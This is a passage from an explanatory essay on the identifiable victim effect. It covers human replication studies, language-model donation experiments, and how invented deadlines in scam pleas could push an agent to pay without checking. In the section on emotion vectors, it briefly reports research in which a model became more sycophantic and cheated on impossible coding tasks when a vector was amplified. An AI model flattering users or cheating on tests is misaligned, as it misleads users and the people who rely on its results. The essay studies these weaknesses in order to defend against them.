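Kogut and Ritov's next paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), used real money. Students who had just earned 20 shekels gave an average of 10.7 to one identified child and 5.0 to eight identified children. When another experiment made people choose between the child and the group, they favoured the group. Kogut and Ritov call this joint evaluation, as opposed to separate evaluation, in which people judge each request by itself. The comparison corrected the order of priority,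 but according to Small and colleagues, fewer people gave and the average gift was smaller when donors saw both requests together.

Identifying a victim may also cancel donors' usual preference for people nearby. In *How far is the suffering?*, Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018) asked 215 Israeli students to imagine that a sick child lived in their neighbourhood, their town or somewhere in their country. Students offered less to an anonymous child who lived further away, but distance made little difference when the child had a name and picture. Another study found a similar pattern in real donations to a sick student, identified only by initials. The samples were small, though, and the researchers used a lenient one-sided test.

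### What larger studies found

Small samples are a problem for most of this research. With about 30 people in each group, as in the first Rokia experiment, a difference between groups has to be around half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, a collection of such experiments will show large effects even when the true effect is tiny.

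A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found that identifying a victim had a weak overall effect, a correlation of 0.05. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a study of the same effect in language models, gives Lee and Feeley's results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The d was 0.10 for a single identified victim and almost zero for identified groups. The $1.66 gap in the first Rokia experiment is a d of nearly 0.9, whereas a d of 0.10 would have been a gap of about 20 cents.

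Even 0.10 may be too high. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) note that the three studies in the meta-analysis with the most statistical power found effects close to zero. They also describe a reanalysis by Maier, Wong and Feldman, who adjusted the pooled data for publication bias. The effect nearly disappeared, and the evidence favoured no effect over some effect by about 15 to 1. Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment with a large sample and hypothetical donations, and found no effect. They had preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. The *Sympathy and callousness* page in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as failed.

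Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's study of distress with 1,835 Americans, who imagined having $5 to give. Participants said they would give $2.75 to one child with a name and photograph, and $2.85 to one anonymous child. For a group of eight children, they would give $2.72 with names and photographs and $2.70 without them. The single named child did not cause extra distress either.

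No money changed hands, and many people hit the $5 limit, which may have hidden some differences. The children's faces were also slightly distorted to protect their privacy, which may have weakened the effect of showing them. But the measure could still detect favouritism. When the researchers described the eight children as Russian, people offered $2.22, compared with $2.80 when the children were American.

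The effect has also failed to appear when the money was real. *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (2024), by Vu, Molho and colleagues, reports two experiments with about 3,500 people and real donations to children in poor communities. Participants could take 60 pence for themselves and leave a child 10, or take 50 and leave the child 50. In the first experiment, which copied Small and Loewenstein's method, 93% chose the generous option when the researchers had already picked the child, and 92% when they had yet to pick one. In the second, 91% chose it for a child with a name, age and photograph, and 93% for an anonymous child.

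Vu and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since there is little room to improve on 92%. That is a reasonable explanation for the results above, but they also ran a version in which participants had to click a button to find out what each option would do for the child. Many chose not to, and generosity fell far below 92%. Participants were still no more generous to the child with a name and photograph (64%) than to the anonymous one (66%). In the same version of the first experiment, they were slightly more generous to a child already picked than to one yet to be picked, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

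Other recent work is mixed. Majumder and colleagues list a 2022 study in which Swedes said they would give more to a single victim but didn't. They also list a 2023 analysis of large real-world appeals in which adding a photograph raised donations, although the results didn't fit the singularity effect.

On this evidence, a name by itself probably adds little or nothing to the average donation, and a photograph may help in some appeals. The teaching result is also less secure than its fame suggests, because a lesson can reduce favouritism towards a named victim only if that favouritism exists. Rokia did draw more than $2.30 in three separate experiments, but the same team ran all three with the same letter. The finding that people pay too little attention to numbers holds up better. In the study by Majumder and colleagues, donors offered about as much to save one child as to save eight.

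### Is it a mistake to favour an identified person?

If people do sometimes favour identified victims, they might be right to. In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the duty people feel to save an identifiable person who is about to die, even at a cost they would not accept to prevent the same death in advance.

Jenni and Loewenstein found some evidence of this feeling among travellers at an airport. Some imagined running a hospital and refusing an expensive treatment with a 0.1% chance of saving a child with lead poisoning. Others imagined refusing to pay for a screening programme when there was a 0.1% chance that any local child would be exposed to a fatal dose. In both stories a child then died, and travellers given the hospital story felt more responsible for the death.

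Philosophers disagree about whether such feelings should guide policy. Jenni and Loewenstein quote Douglas MacLean's complaint that costly rescues "defy economic or even risk-minimizing sense". They also cite Allan Gibbard, who considers it immoral to do nothing when identifiable lives can be saved.

Suppose a company employs 1,000 miners and one of them is trapped. It can afford either to dig him out or to strengthen the tunnels, which would prevent five deaths over the next ten years. The best argument for strengthening the tunnels is that before the accident, all the miners, including the trapped man, would have chosen it for purely selfish reasons. Each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the trapped man and a 5 in 1,000 chance of being someone the stronger tunnels would save.

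The best argument for the rescue is that the trapped man has the strongest claim when we compare the miners' complaints one at a time. He will certainly die if the company leaves him, whereas each of the others faces an extra risk of about 1 in 200 if it leaves the tunnels as they are. Some contractualists, who think a principle is fair only if nobody could reasonably reject it, find this persuasive because it doesn't let many small complaints together outweigh one very large one.

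The main question is whether to judge a complaint by the risk somebody faces now or by what eventually happens to them. Each of the five miners who will die in the weak tunnels will lose as much as the trapped man. Jenni and Loewenstein report a similar point from the economist Kip Viscusi, that every statistical victim is identified in the end. They add the example of a vaccine that will kill ten people. If those ten have a hidden sensitivity that nobody can test for, they already face certain death, whereas if they are simply unlucky, everybody faces a small risk. It is hard to see why that difference should matter.

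That objection seems strong enough to rule out an unlimited duty of rescue, but it is compatible with giving rescue a modest priority. The trapped miner is known to be in danger, while the five future deaths are an estimate that may be wrong. The company may also be able to strengthen the tunnels next year, but the trapped man can't wait. These reasons to act on known, immediate danger apply whether or not anybody knows the victim's name.

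Most of the experiments above therefore have little to do with the rule of rescue. Kogut and Ritov's anonymous child was already in hospital and dying, just like the child with the photograph. The 11 million Ethiopians were already hungry. Habitat's four families needed a house just as badly before the charity chose one of them. Donors who favoured the named or chosen victim in these cases were responding to the presentation, and the arguments for rescuing trapped miners don't justify that preference.

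The way an appeal is presented can affect how much people give, even when the victim stays the same. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes a study by Thomas Talhelm and colleagues in which 345 people read an appeal for a seriously ill girl and could give away up to 100 tokens, later exchanged for money. When the appeal came from a human fundraiser, people gave 75 tokens if it was in the third person and 50 if it was in the first. When it came from an AI, they gave 45 tokens for the third-person version and 70 for the first-person one. Given the history of the Rokia experiments, effects this large need repeating before anyone relies on them. In a later experiment by the same team, the pattern disappeared when the appeal was for an anonymous group.

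A principal can reasonably tell an agent to give extra weight to people in immediate danger. An unnamed patient qualifies if a hospital confirms that they will die this week without treatment. A stranger's message about a dying girl called Rokia isn't enough, even with a convincing photograph, because the agent still doesn't know that anyone is in danger. Jenni and Loewenstein warn that a policy of favouring identified victims encourages advocates to put such victims forward, and a lying requester can invent one.

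## How language models respond to a named victim

In April 2026, Raiyan gave a version of the Rokia experiment to 16 language models from nine organisations. The prompts told each model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children, though no money changed hands. Some prompts then described one hungry child, either Rokia or one of four others, such as nine-year-old Moussa from Niger. The rest gave the famine figures that Small and colleagues had used. Raiyan collected 51,955 usable answers across ten experiments. Five of these mainly measured the models' preferences, and the other five tried to change them with lessons about the bias, side-by-side choices, warm-up exercises or instructions on how to reason.

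In the basic experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to a named child and $3.79 to the famine victims, a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.223). This is about twice the effect Lee and Feeley found for people considering a single identified victim. The differences between models were much larger.

| Model | Named child | Famine figures | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
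| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
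| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | -0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | -0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | -0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | $1.40 | $3.00 | -0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | -0.85 |

Eight models clearly favoured the named child, and two, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek R1, clearly favoured the famine victims. The other six showed no reliable difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the full $5 every time, so neither could have shown a preference. The base version of Llama 3 8B has a large negative score, but few of its answers were usable. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from February 2026, and Raiyan warns that the results may not hold for their successors.

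Raiyan concludes that models specialised in reasoning, which work through a problem at length before answering, reverse the effect. The table offers little support for this. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also reasoning models, yet they are among the models that favoured the named child most. Claude Opus 4.6, which Raiyan counts as a reversal, barely had a preference. Its averages and effect size correspond to giving the famine victims $3 in all 65 answers, and giving the named child $3 in 62 answers and $2 in three.

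Some of the other scores depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always picks the most likely words, GPT-OSS-120B gave slightly more to the famine victims ($4.20) than to the named child ($3.80). At 0.7, it gave the named child $5.00 and the famine victims $2.80. GPT-5.2 changed in the opposite direction, from favouring the named child by 40 cents at zero to favouring the famine victims by a dollar at 0.7. A company that builds an agent on either model could get either bias depending on the temperature, which it may not have considered.

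The number of trials also makes the scores for single models look more reliable than they are. Most models in the table answered 130 times but read only five versions of each text. At a temperature of 0.7, every model that completed all its trials had averages that were exact multiples of 20 cents, as would happen if it gave the same whole-dollar answer on all ten attempts at each version. A model's score may therefore contain little more information than ten answers would. Kimi K2.5, at the top of the table, gave only 35 usable answers.

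A smaller problem is that the pooled averages of $4.06 and $3.79 don't match Raiyan's own breakdown by temperature. That breakdown gives $3.62 and $3.32 at temperature zero, and $3.52 and $3.40 at 0.7, and no mixture of those produces the pooled averages. The average for the named child is higher in every version, by between 12 and 30 cents.

### One child, eight children, three million

Models gave less when more children were starving in another of Raiyan's experiments, which varied the number of hungry children in Mali from one to 3 million. The average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for 3 million. In what psychologists call psychophysical numbing, each extra victim adds less to people's concern. Numbing alone would make gifts rise more slowly as the number of children grew, not fall.

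Part of the fall in gifts may come from the loss of a name, because the text about a single victim described "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the larger groups were anonymous. As with the original famine letter, a small gift also makes less visible difference to a larger group, although $5 would still help one child among the 3 million. The number of victims explained only about 6% of the variation in gifts. It had a large effect on gifts from Llama 3 70B and no effect on those from Granite 3.3 8B or Qwen3 235B.

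The comparison between one child and eight is better controlled, because Raiyan gave the eight children names and stories too. When asked to help with medical treatment, models gave $3.33 to one anonymous child and $3.13 to eight. With full stories, including details such as Rokia's braids and Moussa's wide smile, they gave about $3.59 in both cases. Identifying the children added 26 cents for one child and 46 cents for the group. In Kogut and Ritov's experiment, identification raised giving only for the single child.

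The models didn't show the singularity effect, but the amounts they donated, like people's donations, didn't depend on how many children the money might help. If agents with real budgets behaved the same way, someone asking on behalf of eight sick children would get no more than someone asking on behalf of one.

### What a name adds

A name by itself may not increase donations. Raiyan built up the description of one sick child in six steps. Stating the child's age raised the average gift by 38 cents, more than any other step. Adding that the child was a girl, that her name was Rokia and that she came from Bamako brought the average back down to $3.27. Only a full story raised it again, to $3.62.

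Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and guesses that a few bare facts make a child seem like an entry in a database. The jump when the text gave an age could be a response to vulnerability, as Raiyan acknowledges, since a seven-year-old is more helpless than a victim of unknown age. The full story also added evidence of need, that Rokia weighed only 28 pounds, so a model that gave more after reading it may have been responding to that fact.

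The same problem is more serious in an experiment on distance, where identifying the victim had by far its largest effect. The victims were Emily in Appalachia, Katya in Moldova and Rokia in Mali. Emily got $4.08 on average and Rokia $3.80, while appeals using statistics about children in the same regions got between $2.80 and $2.88. The effect size (d) was about 1 or higher at every distance, compared with 0.22 in the basic experiment.

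The texts differed in much more than a name. Emily was in hospital, severely underweight and in danger of dying without financial help. The matching statistics described 50,000 children in the region with serious illnesses their families couldn't afford to treat, but mentioned no deaths and no particular treatment that a donation would pay for. A sensible donor with no bias towards named children could therefore still prefer to help Emily. The basic experiment has a milder form of this flaw, which comes from the original letters. The text about Rokia said that the gift would change her life for the better, while the famine text included no promises.

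Distance had little effect by comparison. The 28-cent gap between Emily and Rokia came largely from GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to Emily, the American child, and $2.76 to Rokia, the Malian child. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 gave $5 to a named child wherever she lived.

### Answering as a person would

In nine of the ten experiments, Raiyan instructed the models to answer "as a person would". Only the basic experiment also included prompts without it. A model could follow this instruction by predicting how a typical participant would respond, which may have little to do with how it would spend a principal's money.

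The models may also have recognised the test. Rokia's description comes almost word for word from the 2007 experiment, and nearly all the models could explain the identifiable victim effect when Raiyan asked about it. But if the models were simply repeating famous psychology results, they should also have favoured one identified child over eight, and on average they did not.

The instruction to answer like a person complicates another result. In one of Raiyan's experiments, every model read a note about the identifiable victim effect before choosing how much to give. Two versions of the note described the effect. A third called it irrational and told the model to be consistent and give where the money would do the most good. The effect size (d) was 0.27 after the third note, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 after the others, and the differences were not statistically significant. This may not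 show that models can't set the bias aside when told to, because they had been told both to be rational and to respond like people, whom the note had just described as irrational.

Raiyan also didn't ask the models how likely the need was to be real, and there was little reason to doubt it because the appeal came from a well-known charity. The gifts therefore mostly reflect how much weight a model gave the victims and how much good it expected the money to do. They are very weak evidence about whether a vivid story makes a model more likely to believe a stranger.

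### Why models might respond to a victim's story

Raiyan's main explanation is instruction tuning, especially the kind that rewards answers human raters like. If raters like sympathetic answers, training could make a model respond more strongly to a suffering child. The best evidence comes from Llama 3 70B, where d was 1.38 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.47 for the base model.

In dollars, the two versions are much closer. The instruction-tuned model gave the named child 99 cents more than the famine victims, and the base model gave the child 86 cents more. The d nearly tripled mainly because the tuned model's answers varied less. The tuned model also gave far more than the base model to both recipients, with $1.89 more for the named child and $1.76 more for the famine victims. It always gave the named child the full $5, so its preference might have been stronger without a limit. Even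 so, this pair of models is weak evidence that tuning makes a model favour named victims in particular.

The other comparisons don't help much. The tuned version of Llama 3 8B gave everybody $5, and the base version produced too few usable answers. GPT-OSS-120B strongly favoured the named child at the higher temperature, while GPT-OSS-20B did not. Raiyan interprets this as a sign that alignment training goes deeper in the larger model, but comparing two models from one family can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

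Raiyan also tested whether distress explained the gifts. In the experiment with one child or eight, each model rated how upset and how sympathetic it felt. Distress statistically accounted for about 27% of the effect of identification on gifts, and sympathy for about 6%. This resembles what Kogut and Ritov found in people. But the prompt made the models state their donation before giving the ratings. Because a language model generates each word based on the words before it, the written ratings can't have influenced the gift, but the gift could easily have influenced the ratings. A model that has just given $5 to a dying child is likely to write next that it is very upset.

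The ratings could still reflect something inside the model that affected both answers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such internal states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories, and extracted a pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector. The vector for desperation was active when the model read a message from somebody who had been out of work for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. The vectors also responded to how serious a situation was. For example, their activity changed when the researchers raised the dose in a message about taking a painkiller from safe to dangerous and left the rest of the message the same.

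These patterns affect what the model does. The vector for "loving" was active just before the model replied to each of a dozen emotional messages, happy or sad. When Sofroniew and colleagues artificially strengthened it, the model became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. In one test, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. The model normally disagreed politely, but with the vector strengthened it suggested the user might have extraordinary intuition.

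A victim's story could plausibly change a model's decision in the same way, whether or not the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also didn't test donations, and the model they studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5, isn't one of Raiyan's sixteen. The most closely related model Raiyan tested, Claude Opus 4.6, gave almost the same amount to the named child and the famine victims.

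Their findings also cast doubt on both of Raiyan's explanations. The emotion vectors seem to come largely from the model's initial training on human writing. Later training, which turned the model into an assistant, made it gloomier, more reflective and less enthusiastic. It isn't obvious that this would make it more easily moved by a sad story. Strengthening the desperation vector also made the model cheat more on impossible coding tasks, in some cases without any emotional language in its output. What a model writes about its feelings is therefore a poor guide to whether these patterns influenced it. A better test would measure whether Rokia's story activates the vectors more than the famine figures do, then suppress the vectors and check whether the model gives less.

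Training a model to sound warm may make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the AI's replies to sound warmer. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs.

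If this extends to pleas for help, a warm agent might believe a sad stranger too readily, which would raise p as well as w. But Ibrahim and colleagues didn't study giving, and their questions had known answers. A model can check the claim that the earth is flat against what it has learned, but it has learned nothing that would let it check a stranger's story about an uncle.

Warmth itself may not cause the drop in accuracy seen in models trained to be warm. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three models on similar conversations without making the replies warmer. These models got worse about as much as the warm ones, and sometimes more. For example, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9 points on a test of truthfulness with either kind of training. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between the casual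 conversations used in training and the factual questions used in testing.

However, Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a control, training three of their models on the same conversations with deliberately cold replies. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The data alone can't easily explain that, although short, direct replies may be better practice for factual questions. Shi and colleagues also found some evidence against warmth. When they used training data that matched the tests more closely, all three models scored worse on honesty under pressure if every reply was warm than if the tone suited the task. Warmth therefore probably does some harm, but less than a comparison without the right control would suggest. Raiyan's comparison of the two Llama 3 70B models has no such control, so it can't show which part of instruction tuning made the difference.

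Models may also rate people's character more highly if they have suffered harm. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), several models rated people's moral character on a nine-point scale. The victim of a minor harm scored 1.9 points higher than a non-victim with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.4 higher with ChatGPT 5 Thinking, 0.7 higher with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.5 higher with DeepSeek V3.1. DeepSeek's gap was close to the human one, and the others were larger. An agent with this tendency might trust a requester more merely for claiming to be a victim. However, a model that rates victims' character more highly won't necessarily believe them or pay them.

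### Why somebody needs the money

Most pleas explain how the person got into trouble, and models respond strongly to the explanation. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, tested 14 models on 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the requests by hand, basing their content on 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns. In the task closest to an agent's work, a model divided $10,000 among two, four or five people.

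Each request came in five versions that differed only in the cause of the hardship. In one set, a person had lost most of their work because they had no car, and they were two months behind on rent. In the first version, the person didn't explain what had happened to the car. In the other four, they had been in an accident, had ignored engine trouble until the car broke down, had crashed while driving drunk, or had crashed while driving drunk and since started counselling.

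When models saw all five versions together and divided $10,000 among the five people, those whose hardship had an outside cause, such as an accident or a layoff, got an average of $469 more than those who had made an ordinary mistake. People who had made an ordinary mistake got $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause, such as drunk driving. A sentence about counselling or treatment added an average of $795. These differences are large compared with the average share of $2,000. Grok 4.20 raised the $795 average by giving $3,508 more to people who were getting help. The average for the other 13 models was about $590.

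Names that signalled race or gender mattered much less. When requests were identical except for the name, most models split the money equally, and the average gap between White and other claimants was $36. It rose to $121 when Lukk also varied the stories, which made the comparison less obvious. The gap between men and women likewise rose from $25 to $102. The models may have recognised the simpler version as a test for bias, or they may have learned from similar examples to treat such requests equally. Lukk's data can't separate these explanations.

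The difference between the effects of causes and names is smaller when both are measured the same way. The $469 gap comes from requests that were identical except for the cause. When Lukk also varied the stories, as in the test of names, the median gap between outside causes and ordinary mistakes was $165 in a subset of the requests, not far above the $121 gap for race. Telling the models to consider who would benefit most raised the $165 gap to $280, and telling them to consider who was most deserving raised it to $381.

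However, models responded far more consistently to the cause of a claimant's need. In every task, nearly every model favored claimants whose need had an outside cause over those who had made an ordinary mistake. The direction of racial bias depended on the task. Models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than White ones when they read one request at a time, but ranked Asian claimants slightly lower when they compared several.

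In Lukk's benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 responded most strongly to the cause, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded least. But in Raiyan's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 responded almost the same way to a named child as to famine figures. An agent that isn't swayed by a vivid victim may therefore still be very sensitive to other parts of the story. Lukk's benchmark can't test the identifiable victim effect, because every claimant had a name. The models also had to answer with only numbers, and their reasoning was turned off or limited where possible, so an agent that deliberates might divide the money differently.

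The cause of a hardship, unlike a child's braids, can be a legitimate reason to give more or less. People surveyed in Western countries consider someone less deserving if they caused their own problems, and some egalitarian philosophers think society should compensate people for bad luck but not for bad choices. The opposing view is that someone facing eviction needs the rent money whatever the cause. Lukk uses human attitudes only as a reference point and is concerned about models that punish people for stigmatised causes such as addiction.

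The cause of somebody's hardship can also affect how much good the money will do. Paying a month's rent may achieve less if they lost their job through drinking and still drink, so treatment is relevant even for an agent that doesn't consider blame. A principal who wants an agent to consider only the benefit of helping should say so, since the models in Lukk's study otherwise favoured the blameless.

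But relevance doesn't make a claim more likely to be true, and a cause is as easy to invent as a vivid detail. Somebody who ignored engine trouble can write that another car hit them, and that one-sentence change is worth $469 on Lukk's figures. An agent that rewards blameless causes without checking them gives more money to people who lie than to people who admit their mistakes. Only about 1% of the GoFundMe campaigns mentioned a stigmatised cause, which may mean that people already know to leave it out.

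An admission of fault is also slight evidence that a story is true. Someone inventing a plea can choose any cause and has little reason to choose drunk driving, so a confession should be rarer in false pleas than in true ones. Yet the models gave the least to people who confessed and hadn't sought help. An agent that gives less money because of a confession should at least count the confession as evidence that the story is true. It should count only slightly, because liars would start confessing too if that got them more money.

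## Invented deadlines

A deadline can change an agent's decision without making the need seem more likely to be real or more severe. If a requester says that an uncle is ill and that the clinic closes at six, the closing time is almost no evidence of the illness. But an agent that believes the deadline may conclude that there is no time to call the clinic, and then it has only the requester's story to go on. A phone call that would otherwise take little effort now seems to put the uncle's life at risk.

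### The fake family emergency

Scammers have long used this technique on people. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the example of Myra, whose grandson Jon is spending the summer in Mexico. A caller who says he is Jon's friend Max tells her that the police arrested Jon last night. He says Jon needs $500 for bail and another $700 to get his passport back, and that Myra mustn't tell Jon's parents because he is embarrassed. Myra thanks Max, hangs up and calls Jon, who is on his way to class.

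Most of the script in a family emergency scam exists to stop the victim from checking the story. According to the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, the caller says that the matter is urgent, that nobody else can help and that it should stay secret. Secrecy stops the victim from asking another relative. The caller also demands payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency or gift card. These payments are hard to reverse, so discovering the truth an hour later is little help. Some callers clone the relative's voice from a short recording, so a familiar voice doesn't prove that the call is genuine. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) explains that scammers also try to keep people on the phone, because a calmer friend or relative might see through the lies.

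The recommended checks take a few minutes, a delay that would almost never matter to someone who really was in jail. The victim can call the relative on a number they already know, contact another family member, or ask a question only the real person could answer, such as where they spent last Thanksgiving.

Losses from scams like this are large but hard to separate from losses to other fraud. Imposter scams, in which the scammer pretends to be a person or organisation the victim trusts, accounted for $3.5 billion of the roughly $16 billion that people reported losing to fraud in 2025, according to the FTC. About four in five people who reported an imposter scam had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700 (Quartz, 2026).

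The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses from complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Confidence and romance fraud, a category that includes fake emergencies involving grandchildren, accounted for $929 million, of which people aged 60 and over lost $584 million. Much of this fraud has little to do with deadlines, though, since romance scammers usually spend weeks or months building a relationship before they mention money. The FBI separately reports just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams that used cloned voices. The true figure is probably higher, because victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it.

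None of these figures shows how much money was lost because of a deadline. They are based on complaints, which many victims never file. Adding the two agencies' totals could also count some losses twice, because the same person may report a loss to both.

### Why hurrying people works

Deadlines also affect how people think. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) argued that as fear, hunger, pain and other "visceral factors" intensify, they crowd out a person's other goals and focus attention on the present. Con artists are good at arousing pity or greed quickly, and Loewenstein suggested that they insist on immediate action because they know these feelings soon fade. On this account, the deadline pushes Myra to decide while she is still frightened.

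This explanation is plausible, but Loewenstein offered con artists as an illustration and had no experiment on them. It also fits awkwardly with the paper's claim that intense visceral states make people more selfish, which implies that a frightened person should be less willing to help a stranger. Family emergencies may avoid this problem because sending the money also relieves the victim's own fear. Loewenstein also gives an example without deception, labour negotiations that run through the night as a strike deadline approaches, as they often do. The last sessions rarely produce new information, but tired people may make concessions to get some sleep.

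Another explanation is that people in a hurry reason less. *Understanding Scam Victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) draws seven principles from *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series that tried hundreds of common scams on unsuspecting members of the public. A fake emergency uses two of them. The time principle is that people under time pressure decide differently, settling for whatever looks good enough. The kindness principle is that most people like to help, which hustlers exploit with sad personal stories and appeals that follow disasters.

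Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that the series was television, not a controlled experiment, so it can show that scams with deadlines work but not how much the deadlines help. Experiments with phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, can measure that difference, and their results are mixed. In some conditions, urgent wording has made people more likely to reply and less likely to look anything up. But persuasion techniques don't reliably raise the average response, and much depends on the email's topic.

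As a defence, Stajano and Wilson propose deciding on the procedure before the pressure starts. Armed forces do this for dangerous situations that need a fast response, such as challenging a stranger at a checkpoint. The guard follows set steps, so urgency is less likely to make them skip a check. The procedure also relieves them of some responsibility, which matters when somebody is shouting that a delay will be the guard's fault.

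### Paying now or checking first

A real deadline can be a good reason to skip a check, and the expected-value rule from earlier shows when. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pleas are true, and helping costs $300 each time but is worth $5,000 if the need is real. If the agent pays everyone immediately, it spends $300,000 and produces benefits worth $500,000, a net gain of $200 per plea, even though 90% of the money goes to liars.

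The agent could instead check each plea first, for $5, and pay only when the check confirms the story. If the check is as accurate as the earlier call to the hospital, which confirmed 70% of true pleas and 2% of false ones, the agent pays 70 honest requesters and 18 liars. Paying each honest requester gains $4,700 after the cost of the payment, or $329,000 in total. Subtracting the $5,400 paid to liars and $5,000 for the checks leaves $318,600, or about $319 per plea, which is $119 more than paying at once.

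Delay reduces this advantage. Let *d* be the chance that, when a need is real, waiting for the check makes the help useless. If the agent finds out that it is too late and keeps its $300, it loses that fraction of the $329 it would have gained per plea. The value of checking first, in dollars per plea, is then:

329 × (1 − *d*) − 10.40

The $10.40 covers the checks and the payments to liars. Checking first is better as long as the result is more than $200. That requires 1 − *d* to be more than 210.40 ÷ 329, or about 64%, so *d* must be less than about 36%. (If the agent can't tell that it is too late and pays anyway, the limit is about 34%.)

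An invented deadline works by inflating *d*. An agent that believes every deadline treats *d* as 100%, so it skips the check and pays. Skipping the check helps liars far more than honest people. A liar who is checked has a 2% chance of getting $300, worth $6 on average. If a deadline persuades the agent to skip the check, the liar gets the full $300, which is 50 times as much. An honest requester's chance of payment rises only from 70% to 100%.

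However, a deadline can't justify granting a request that isn't worth granting on the evidence the agent already has. Suppose the help would be worth only $1,000. Paying at once would then lose $200 per plea on average, while checking first would gain about $39 if there were no hurry. If a deadline rules out checking, the agent should decline. When there is no time to check, it should act on its current estimate of need, whether that favors paying or declining. Scammers depend on people treating the lack of time as a reason to say yes.

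Some requests don't need a check even when there is no hurry. If helping costs only $20, as a referral to an ambulance service might, acting at once is worth $480 per plea. Checking first is worth at most $343, mainly because the check fails to confirm 30 of every 100 true pleas. There is also no point in checking before making the $300 payment if the chance that a plea is true is already above about 17%, because the need would then be probable enough to justify paying even if the check failed to confirm it.

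### Evidence for the deadline

The agent therefore needs evidence for the deadline as well as for the need. For *d* to be high, the deadline must be real, the check must take too long, and late help must be worth little. Suppose that 60% of the deadlines in true pleas are real, that the check would overrun half of those, and that late help is useless in half of the cases where it does. Then *d* is 15%, well below the 36% limit, and the agent should check. A principal can improve on these guesses by counting how often a check made help arrive too late for past requests that turned out to be true.

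Late help is often still useful. Reports of scammers impersonating the government rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of fake text messages about unpaid road tolls (FTC, 2026). The messages threaten a late fee or a suspended vehicle registration if the driver doesn't pay right away. Even if a message were real, a driver who took ten minutes to contact the toll agency would probably lose nothing, and at worst might owe a late fee.

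Someone other than the requester usually sets a real deadline. For example, a court schedules an eviction hearing, and an airline sets a flight's departure time. An agent may be able to confirm the deadline with that party in minutes, even when investigating the hardship would take days. If the court's records list the requester's hearing for tomorrow morning, both the deadline and the need become more believable. But a liar can use a real deadline in a false story. A pharmacy's website may confirm that it closes at six without showing that the requester has a prescription waiting there.

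If a deadline gets shorter after the requester learns that the agent plans to check the story, the change is evidence against the claim. Landlords and hospitals don't set deadlines to prevent an agent's checks, but a liar can. For example, a requester might say the money must arrive today, learn that the agent will call the hospital, and then say it must arrive within ten minutes. This isn't conclusive, since frightened people also exaggerate when they think they might lose the chance of help.

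Mentioning a deadline may be a reason for doubt, because liars have more to gain from one. Suppose that deadlines appear in 30% of true pleas and 60% of false ones. A deadline then lowers the chance that a plea is true from 10% to about 5.3%, and paying at once loses about $37 per plea instead of gaining $200. Checking first would still gain about $162 if there were time. If there weren't, the agent should decline. These percentages are only illustrative, and for some kinds of request deadlines could easily be more common in true pleas. Almost everyone who asks for help with an eviction has a deadline, so an agent that distrusted them for it would turn away people it was meant to help.

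### Telling a language model to hurry

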